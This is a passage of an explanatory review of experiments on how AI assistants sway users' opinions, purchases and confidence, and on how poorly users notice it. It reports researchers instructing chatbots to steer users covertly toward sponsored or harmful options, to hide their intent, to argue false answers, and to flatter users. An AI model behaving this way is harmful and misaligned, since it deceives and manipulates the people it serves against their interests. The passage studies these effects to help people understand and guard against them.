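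This can't be the whole explanation if, as Science News reports, even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position. They might have read an argument on the screen and put it in their own words. They also chose whether to accept anything, so they weren't a random sample. Many of them had probably rejected the suggestions because they disagreed, in which case comparing them with the control group would make the assistant's influence look smaller than it was.

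*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another way an assistant could influence people who reject its wording. People who write with AI move from finding ideas in their own memory to evaluating and developing the ideas that the AI suggests. Suppose a woman pauses while writing about the death penalty. On her own, she might have remembered a murder case she once read about, but the assistant offers a constitutional argument first. She may evaluate the argument carefully, delete the suggestion and write her own paragraph about the constitution. She would be right to say that she judged every suggestion on its merits, but she can't judge the essay she would have written about the murder case, because she never wrote it.

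Naaman told Science News that he now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This gives him a record of his original view to compare with what he ends up writing. Most people who use autocomplete have no such record, and their memory of their original view is likely to be unreliable.

### Why the warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither warning reduced the shift.

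Warnings have worked in some other experiments, but these may have failed because they prompted people to look for false statements. News reports describe them as similar to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, or as a caution about misinformation. The suggestion about the death penalty was an argument, and a writer who checked it for errors might well find none. Any harm would have come from which arguments the assistant offered.

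People who are warned about an assistant's bias after using it can correct for the bias accurately only if they know how far it moved their opinion. A person who thinks the assistant had no effect will see nothing to correct, even if she accepts that it was biased. Similarly, jurors can accept a judge's instruction to disregard a piece of evidence and still not know what they would have thought without it.

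### AI summaries of customer reviews

For many products, Amazon shows an AI-written summary of customer reviews, headed "Customers say". *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) used these summaries to compare what influenced people with what they said had helped them. In the experiment, 278 Americans considered whether to buy a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of garbage bags. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to turn praise into criticism or the reverse, and they used either favourable or unfavourable reviews.

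The researchers measured each source's influence as the change in a person's rating immediately after seeing it. This comes closer to measuring influence on an individual than the autocomplete experiments do, although people also change their ratings for no particular reason. On average, the AI summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points on a five-point scale in the direction of its verdict. It had much more effect when people saw it before the reviews, which is where Amazon puts it. The reviews had about the same effect in either position.

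At the end, participants ranked the description, the AI summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but Wang and colleagues calculate that it had influenced them more than the reviews in about 27% to 28%. The real share may be higher. People ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had influenced them more in 27.8% of cases for intention to buy and 28.3% for attitudes. Those cases alone account for the whole 27% to 28%, so that figure could be right only if nobody who was influenced more by the summary ever ranked it above the reviews.

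There are other reasons for caution about the gap. The researchers asked about helpfulness, not influence, and a person can know that a summary affected her but still consider it unhelpful, especially if the reviews then contradicted it. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Finally, random changes in ratings would produce some of the same pattern. Participants ranked the reviews above the summary about 84% of the time, so when chance made the summary look like the stronger influence, the case would usually count as one in which the person underrated the AI.

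People had some insight into what had influenced them. The sources they ranked higher tended to have influenced them more, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of about 0.2. Their rankings matched the stronger influence in about two-thirds of cases, but someone with no self-knowledge would have done about as well by always ranking the reviews first.

Many of these participants already distrusted the AI. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI," and when the summary and the reviews disagreed, people mostly sided with the reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that making people more sceptical of AI would help much, and suggest showing them afterwards which source had influenced them. More simply, shops could put the summary below the reviews, where it had little influence, though it would then save customers less time.

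### Advertising inside a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can work advertisements into its advice, while a search page shows them in their own space. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT that inferred a user's interests and personality from the conversation and mentioned suitable products in its answers. They gave 179 people a chatbot with either no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or disclosed advertisements.

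Even with the disclosure, 49% of people noticed no advertisements. Each of the three groups had only about 60 people, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The figure also depends on the word "advertisement", because participants often saw that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't consider it an advertisement. Very few clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, which is a poor check when somebody is paying for it to promote things. The findings cover what people saw and how they rated the answers, but not how far the advertisements changed what they would buy.

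In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what people chose and whether they noticed any influence on their choice. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a Kindle title to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue to be "sponsored". Participants used either a search page or a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

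| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

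Researchers asked people whether they had perceived any bias or steering and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each person was scored on the share of their named products that were sponsored, or zero if they had perceived no bias, and the detection score is the average across people. It measures whether people detected the bias, not whether they thought it had affected their choice.

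Almost nobody detected the promotion on the search page, but it also had little influence on what people chose. They picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, which is too close to the 20% expected by chance to count as an effect. The persuasive chatbot is more worrying, because it had a large effect and only 22.3% of people reported any bias. Those who did named the right products with 80% accuracy, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place.

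These figures suggest that some of the people who were swayed didn't notice, which averages usually can't show. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one led at least 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, but only 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if all 22 were swayed, that leaves at least 12 in 100 whose choice the chatbot changed and who reported no bias, about a third of those swayed. The real number is probably larger, since some people who noticed the steering must have resisted it or would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

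The same calculation is inconclusive for the chatbot that hid its intent. It swayed at least 14 people in 100, and about 15 in 100 reported bias, so everyone it swayed could have noticed, though that would be a remarkable coincidence. Hiding the intent roughly halved the detection score, but it also cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by a third.

The score for the labelled version is especially hard to interpret. Someone could read a "Sponsored" label on a book, consider it fair, and answer that the chatbot wasn't biased. They would score zero even though they had noticed the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not have connected the labels with the question about bias.

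### Agents with hidden aims

Randomly promoting e-books does buyers little harm, because the sponsored titles are no worse than the others on average. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave GPT-4o a hidden aim that conflicted with the user's interests. Their 233 participants considered made-up financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

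Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an AI agent, and rated them again. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent scored 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third agent had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Agent and type of problem | Switched to a harmful option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
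|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, financial | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Hidden aim, financial | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, financial | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Neutral, emotional | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim, emotional | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, emotional | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for the financial problems, 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral one. On either set of figures, the hidden aim greatly increased the rate of harmful choices, by 26 to 33 percentage points. Adding the list of tactics did not raise it further, which suggests that an operator can misuse such a system without knowing any psychology.

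Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but they infer this from ratings of helpfulness and never asked about hidden motives. Those ratings are weaker evidence than answers to a direct question about bias, because people can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he works on commission. The last column consists of remarks that participants made without prompting, so it sets a lower limit on how many suspected something. The true number could be much higher, since people who doubt an assistant don't necessarily say so when asked for their general impressions.

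Judging by the remarks, the tactics may have made the agent easier to see through when people were making purchases. But each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between 13% and 29% is about six people and could be due to chance. The participants also had nothing at stake and presumably expected a university's assistant to be honest, which would make them easier to mislead than customers spending their own money.

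### Noticing the influence and following it anyway

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that people can notice an influence and still go along with it, although the e-book and autocomplete studies suggest that people would be safer if they noticed more. In their preregistered experiment, from September 2026, 240 people ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that were about equally attractive, so there was no correct order. The AI argued for a ranking they had fixed in advance.

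For half of the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and personal circumstances, while keeping the recommendation and evidence the same. Of these 120 people, 71 (59.2%) reconsidered their ranking, compared with 42 of the other 120 (35.0%). The people who received personalised arguments also said that the AI had influenced them more. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings, although people noticed that too.

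In this experiment, reported influence rose along with measured influence, possibly because of the task. People who rank three stocks and then change the order can see that they changed their minds, and they know that somebody was advising them. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people gave their opinions only after writing their replies, and the assistant wasn't presented as an adviser. Whether people notice influence may depend less on how perceptive they are than on whether they have an earlier answer to compare with the new one.

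Rahman and colleagues found that the participants who had felt more influenced didn't rate the AI detectably higher or lower on any of seven measures, including how correct, intelligent and trustworthy it seemed. People whose original ranking was further from the AI's recommendation moved further towards it, but judged its advice less correct. A company that monitored only its users' trust and satisfaction would therefore have seen no sign that personalisation was changing their decisions.

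Nobody had asked these people to resist, and moving to another defensible ranking did them no obvious harm, so it would be too strong to say they failed to. An argument that connects the evidence to a person's goals can also be a better argument for that person. Someone close to retirement, for example, has good reason to care more about risk than a 25-year-old does. But the personalised version contained no new evidence about the stocks, so an investor who changed her ranking because of it should at least be able to say which of her circumstances made the difference.

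### Approving of the influence

Some people notice that they are being influenced and welcome it. A reader who asks a librarian for a recommendation wants a book she wouldn't have found herself. To find out whether people approve of an AI's influence or are unaware of it, researchers can tell them exactly what the AI did and see whether they still accept the result.

Tang and colleagues report that people rated a chatbot's answers as more credible and helpful when the answers contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. Once people learned about the advertising, they described it as manipulative and intrusive.

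In the e-book experiments, most people stood by their choice after learning which titles had been sponsored. Participants could first keep the book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept the book. When they could decide again after the disclosure, that share fell by about five percentage points in each version with a persuasive chatbot, so about one in seven of those who had wanted the book changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning, which suggests that many of them hadn't taken in what the labels meant. People who kept the book still wanted it, but they may have objected to how the chatbot sold it to them.

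In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI, and 11,091 others read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. Writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they used AI. They objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text when the researchers made them aware of the distortions.

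The writers were approving a text rather than a change in their own beliefs, and they may accept a distortion they dislike because the paragraph is better written than anything they would have produced. Their preference still makes the distortions harder to fix. When Röttger and colleagues trained models to reduce the distortions that writers objected to, users accepted the resulting text less often. The distortions also affected readers, who had not been asked to approve them. In a further test with 8,798 people, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and the more the AI distorted, the more its writing persuaded them.

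## Whether people can tell when an AI is right

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot ten questions, accepts all its answers, and is 80% sure of each one. She expects eight to be right, but only six are. Ten answers are too few to prove that she is overconfident, because even if each had an 80% chance of being right, six or fewer would be right about one time in eight. If she had asked 100 questions with the same confidence and only 60 answers were right, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

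The total also doesn't show whether she knows which four answers are wrong. If she is equally sure of all ten, she doesn't know where to start checking. If she is 95% sure of the six right answers and about 58% sure of the four wrong ones, she still expects about eight to be right, but she knows which to check first. For someone who relies on a chatbot and doesn't have time to check everything, knowing which answers to doubt is more useful than guessing the total.

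### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on whether people learn to doubt a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong, and participants in the first two experiments got 49% right, no better than guessing. Of the answers given with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

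Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed the AI to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one for the wrong answer, and a mixed one for the right answer half the time. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others got no feedback.

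The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's original answer | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | Sure and right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | No | Sure and right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
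| 4, AI adviser (140 people) | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser (123 people) | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

People relied much more on the helpful assistant than on the unhelpful one when they got feedback, but about equally on both when they didn't. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed, but the same pattern appeared in the third, which randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

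Feedback didn't fully stop people who were unsure of their answer from relying on an unhelpful assistant. In the first experiment, participants had just seen the assistant get four questions wrong in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its answer to the fifth question.

People seem to start out trusting an AI and stop only when they see it fail. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of its disagreements in the first conversation, before anyone had evidence of its accuracy. A perfect record raised that to only 90%.

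Some people without feedback did suspect a problem. In the second experiment, they estimated that the unhelpful assistant had made errors more often than the helpful one, yet they followed it just as often. Participants also couldn't tell why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought it about equally likely that the unhelpful assistant had made mistakes and that somebody had told it to mislead them. The reason matters because an assistant that was wrong by accident may well be right next time, while one instructed to mislead will not.

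### How the questions affect the results

Jones and colleagues report in their abstract that, without feedback, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time and a helpful one 38% of the time. Both figures come from a final conversation in which both models argued for the wrong answer, so the 38% are people misled by a model that had been right four times before. The gap could easily be chance, since each group had only about 50 people and the margin of error is about 20 points. The result gives no sign that a good record made a model more persuasive, and it is too imprecise to show that a bad record did.

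Both figures would have been much higher with different questions. In the third experiment, participants had answered the last question correctly with about 95% confidence. In the second, they were very unsure about the last question, and the unhelpful assistant succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 48% in the third. Some of those people would have changed their answer anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance on similar questions in the first experiment. When about nine in ten people follow every assistant, a good record can't raise that share by much.

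People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so the questions they were unsure about are closer to ordinary use. Following a fluent adviser is reasonable then if the adviser is usually right, but it becomes a problem when the adviser is wrong and the person has no way to find out.

In the first four conversations, the helpful and unhelpful assistants also each agreed with participants twice and disagreed twice, because participants had been confidently right about two of the questions and confidently wrong about the other two. Without feedback, participants could judge the assistants only by the quality of their arguments. Outside an experiment, people might notice that an assistant that was wrong about everything kept contradicting things they knew. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have prevented this kind of learning.

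People may therefore notice a very unreliable assistant sooner than the experiments suggest. But a typical chatbot is usually right, and its occasional errors are often on subjects the user knows little about, so the clue missing from the experiments would seldom help users spot them.

### Expertise, effort and flattery

People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and, before the conversations, slightly more accurate, but no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so a professional physicist might do better.

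Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, adopted the AI's answer about four percentage points less often. Feedback had a much larger effect, cutting the unhelpful assistant's success rate in the third experiment from 48% to 21%.

The AI also persuaded participants more often in conversations where it flattered them. After the researchers accounted for its other tactics, the odds of agreement were about 1.8 times as high with flattery, which would raise a success rate of 70% to about 81%. An AI may flatter people because they already seem to agree, so the researchers also analysed its opening message alone, accounting for how the participant had begun. The association remained, but they hadn't assigned flattery at random, so flattery may not be the cause. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 both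 persuaded most people on the same questions, although GPT-5 used it in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%.

### Human advisers and the truth

Across all five conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A helpful record increased the AI's success in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but it increased the human advisers' success by only six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

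The human advisers were a weak comparison. They were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, which was the opposite of their own about half of the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. One adviser, arguing for a correct answer, wrote that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity." People may reasonably give an adviser who argues like that little credit for turning out to be right. The comparison doesn't show how people would treat a teacher or a doctor.

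Jones and colleagues also tested for a truth advantage, which had depended on instructions to be accurate in the conspiracy experiments. They pooled 677 disagreements with an AI in which the AI's record could not distort the comparison. The AI won 81% of them when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The advantage grew with participants' confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%.

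The advantage came almost entirely from people who were confident and right, and who presumably knew something that helped them resist. They needed a conversation to use that knowledge. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a message stating that one answer was correct, and true messages persuaded them no better than false ones.

Part of the advantage may have come from the AI conceding when it had to argue for a wrong answer. It did so in 8% of those conversations, compared with one in 1,467 when it argued for a right answer. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine, and GPT-4.5 conceded more than half of the time when it had to argue for day five. Without the concessions, the overall advantage is no longer statistically clear, but the link with confidence remains.

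When people who got no feedback saw through a false argument, they didn't become more suspicious of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates, and nobody was paid for correct answers. People might check more carefully before a medical or financial decision. But they would get less feedback, since the effects of bad advice about a diet or a career can take years to show.

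### Rating one's own work with AI

People can overestimate how well they did on a task when a chatbot helped them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

A second study, with 452 people, added a group without AI and promised a small bonus for accurate estimates.

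| Group | Correct answers out of 20 | Estimated correct answers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI improved people's scores by more than three and a half points but barely changed how much they overestimated them. So people who used AI were overconfident, but AI may not have caused it. However, they expected a smaller share of their errors than people without AI did. The AI users made 6.7 errors and expected 2.9, or 43% of the true number, while the others made 10.3 and expected 6.4, or 62%. An AI user could therefore stop looking for mistakes too early.

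Some of the overestimate seems to come from a mistaken belief about the AI. After the first study, participants guessed that the AI alone would have solved nearly 18 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65 in the researchers' tests. They overrated it by about four points, slightly more than they overrated themselves. When the researchers asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% gave answers that suggested heavy reliance, typically that they copied in the question and accepted the reply.

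They were also poor at judging individual answers. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, there was on average a 62% chance that the person had been more confident in the right one. A 50% chance would mean no insight. Average confidence was 82% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones.

Participants who knew more about the technical side of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical knowledge accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. This knowledge doesn't seem to have helped, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

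AI users sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 points on average. The four groups that had used AI underestimated theirs by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. A possible reason, from Moore and Healy's work on overconfidence, is that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. The admission test is hard enough that the average person without AI gets about half of it wrong.

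### Cognitive surrender

People can use a chatbot and still exercise their own judgement. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator to do a sum, from "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own without evaluating it. They tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

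In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven problems, 121 of them alone and 238 with the option of consulting GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed GPT-4o to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

| Condition | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, gives correct answers | 71.0% |
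| AI available, gives wrong answers | 31.5% |

People consulted the AI on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% overstates how many people the AI misled, because many would have given the same wrong answers without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the whole drop came from problems on which people consulted the AI, and those people would otherwise have done about as well as everyone else, the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations.

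Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Because about half of the AI's answers were wrong, overall accuracy with AI was only about 51%, roughly five points higher than without it. Confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy. People who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

The experiment measured only answers and confidence, so it shows that people followed the AI, but not whether they were in the state of mind that "surrender" describes. Someone might have read the explanation, worked through the problem and made the same mistake. Someone else might have trusted the AI because it had been right about such problems before, which Shaw and Nave agree can be sensible.

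Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, one with time pressure and one with payment and feedback, bringing the total to 1,372 people. Wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy in both. Feedback helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but the two findings can both be true because the unhelpful assistant in those experiments was wrong every time. Shaw and Nave's assistant was right about half of the time, so feedback could teach people to be careful with it but not to ignore it.

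In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition did better on problems where the AI was wrong. They consulted it less, but when they did consult it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. So at least part of their advantage came from working the problem out themselves.

### What people report about their own checking

Researchers can't measure most people's use of AI at work, but they can ask about it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information) and collected 936 examples of how they had used AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying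 and combining what the AI produced.

Self-reports like these can show which tasks people think deserve a check, what they mean by checking, and whether the work feels easier, but not whether someone made a particular check or whether it would have caught an error. People who take pride in their judgement may report more critical thinking than they did. Someone who reports little effort may have skipped a necessary check or used the AI for a routine email that needed none.

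The survey also doesn't show whether confidence in AI makes people check less, or whether checking less keeps them confident because they find fewer errors. The second explanation is plausible because, in the experiments with feedback, people kept trusting an assistant when they never learned about its mistakes.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective use of AI "erodes" people's ability to monitor their own thinking. In one mechanism it describes, an instant, fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to slow down. That would explain why people in these experiments felt so sure. But an hour-long experiment can show only that people misjudge their work while using AI. To show lasting erosion, researchers would have to find it in people who have stopped using AI.

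### Explanations that mislead

Checking an AI's answer by asking for its reasons can backfire, as it did in a preregistered experiment described in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true. An AI then gave them an honest or deceptive verdict on each headline, with or without an explanation.

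Deceptive verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than honest ones, possibly because an honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thinks and so leaves less to change. Deceptive explanations sometimes had more influence on people who felt confident in their own knowledge.

Explanations that had no logical connection to the headline had less influence, which suggests that people check whether a reason supports its conclusion. MIT Media Lab recommends teaching logic as a defence. This would help against careless deception, but not against an invented fact that supports its conclusion, like the shopkeeper survey in the congestion charge example.

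An AI's tone isn't a reliable guide to whether it's right, either. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response, which varied in detail and in how confident it sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted how strongly people held their views, but made fewer of them change sides. Readers may have taken moderate confidence as a sign of care, but a model can produce a careful tone on instruction, whether or not it has grounds for doubt.

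Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they misunderstood which side it was on. In an average, these people would appear to have resisted the AI, though some may have been trying to follow it.

### Agreement that raises certainty

A chatbot can worsen someone's calibration without changing their opinions. If a man is right about 70% of the time when he feels 70% sure, and a chatbot's agreement makes him feel 90% sure of the same opinions, he is overconfident. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users, could make many people overconfident at once.

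*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. They saw that chatbot as unbiased and the one that disagreed as highly biased.

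The researchers traced the increase in certainty mainly to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment mainly to validation. So a chatbot with a neutral tone could still make its users too certain if it gave them only facts that supported their views. Someone who wants to test an opinion would do better to ask for the strongest evidence against it than to ask whether it is right.

The first version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reported two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts. Some of the 1,604 participants discussed a real dispute from their own lives. After sycophantic responses, people were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those responses as better and trusted the AI more. Quarrels rarely have a correct answer against which to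 measure calibration, but the chatbot had only one side of the story, so its agreement gave people little reason to feel more certain.

### Recognising AI-made text and images

In *Fooled Twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) tested whether people can spot deepfakes, which are videos that use AI to alter a person's face or voice. The 210 participants could not reliably tell deepfakes from authentic videos, tended to mistake the fakes for real ones, and overestimated how well they had done. Neither a warning about the dangers of deepfakes nor a payment for correct answers improved their accuracy.

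Those fakes came from much older technology, but later tests with still images gave similar results. Roca and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people who played an online game called "Real or Not". The players were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. That figure doesn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether the players knew how poorly they did.

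Experience can make a large difference in recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by AI, as half of them were. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance. But a majority vote among five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to avoid detection. These five were skilled, careful and paid, and voting cancels out many individual mistakes, so the result shows what is possible with practice rather than what a typical heavy user can do. People who think they can spot AI writing also rarely find out when they were wrong.

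More recently, in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who had talked to GPT-5 said afterwards that their adviser was an AI, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a person. If equal numbers had talked to each, only 64% of the "AI" answers would have been right. People probably recognized the AI by its long, quickly written messages, which an operator could easily shorten or slow down.

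Even if people correctly identify whether a human or an AI wrote a text, they can't tell from that alone whether the text is right, because both humans and AIs can be wrong. In that experiment, the side an adviser had to defend mattered far more than whether the adviser was human.

| Adviser | Made false statements when defending a right answer | Made false statements when defending a wrong answer |
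|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% of conversations | 96% of conversations |
| Human | 35% of conversations | 88% of conversations |

Many of the AI's arguments were accurate and the humans' arguments contained plenty of invented facts, so readers could not reliably judge accuracy by source alone. Of the people who correctly identified the AI, 69% still adopted its answer in the last conversation, when it argued for the wrong answer about half of the time.

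## Complacency about AI and its risks

In most of the experiments so far, people read what an AI wrote and then decided whether to accept it. Errors can also get through because nobody looks for them. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because one assumes that it works. Risk complacency, a broader sense of the word, means being less concerned about a danger than the available evidence supports. A person can have either without the other. For example, someone who fears that AI will end civilisation may still paste a chatbot's answer into a report without reading it.

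### Automation complacency and attention

Psychologists studied automation complacency in aviation and other fields long before chatbots. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central role. Complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot may have to steer by hand and answer the radio while an automatic system monitors the engine. She almost never learns anything new from the engine gauges, and checking them takes time away from steering, so she checks them less and less often. As a result, she misses faults that the system fails to detect.

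Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with automation bias, which leads people who use an imperfect decision aid to make two kinds of error. A doctor might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because her software raised no alarm (an omission error), or stop a safe treatment because the software raised a false alarm (a commission error). Experts and novices were both prone to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. So a company can't assume that a more senior reviewer, or a second one, will solve the problem.

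People can be complacent about an AI's answer without being persuaded by it. A persuaded reviewer has read the AI's argument and come to believe it, whereas a complacent one may have no opinion about the answer she approved. A good counterargument doesn't help someone who isn't checking the answer, and a lighter workload may do little for someone the chatbot has already convinced. Either complacency or persuasion could explain why participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed wrong answers from GPT-4o.

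Checking less isn't always complacent, because checks take time. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a chatbot's reply, and one reply in 50 contains an error that the check would catch. If each error would take an hour to fix later, checking saves an average of 1.2 minutes per reply, which is less than the five minutes it takes. If each error would take ten hours to fix, checking saves 12 minutes and is worth doing. A person who never checks is being sensible in the first case and complacent in the second. To judge whether checking is worthwhile, she needs a rough idea of how often the chatbot is wrong, and she is unlikely to get one if she never checks. When nobody told them the right answers, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues kept following an assistant that was always wrong.

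If the attentional account is right, better AI could make the remaining errors harder to catch. As errors become rarer, checks find them less often, and people shift more of their attention to other work. Fewer errors may still get through overall. But the studies in the review are all at least 16 years old, and reviewing text differs from watching gauges. A gauge takes a second to read, while checking a chatbot's market analysis properly can take as long as writing one, which gives people another reason to skip it.

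### Persuasion bombing

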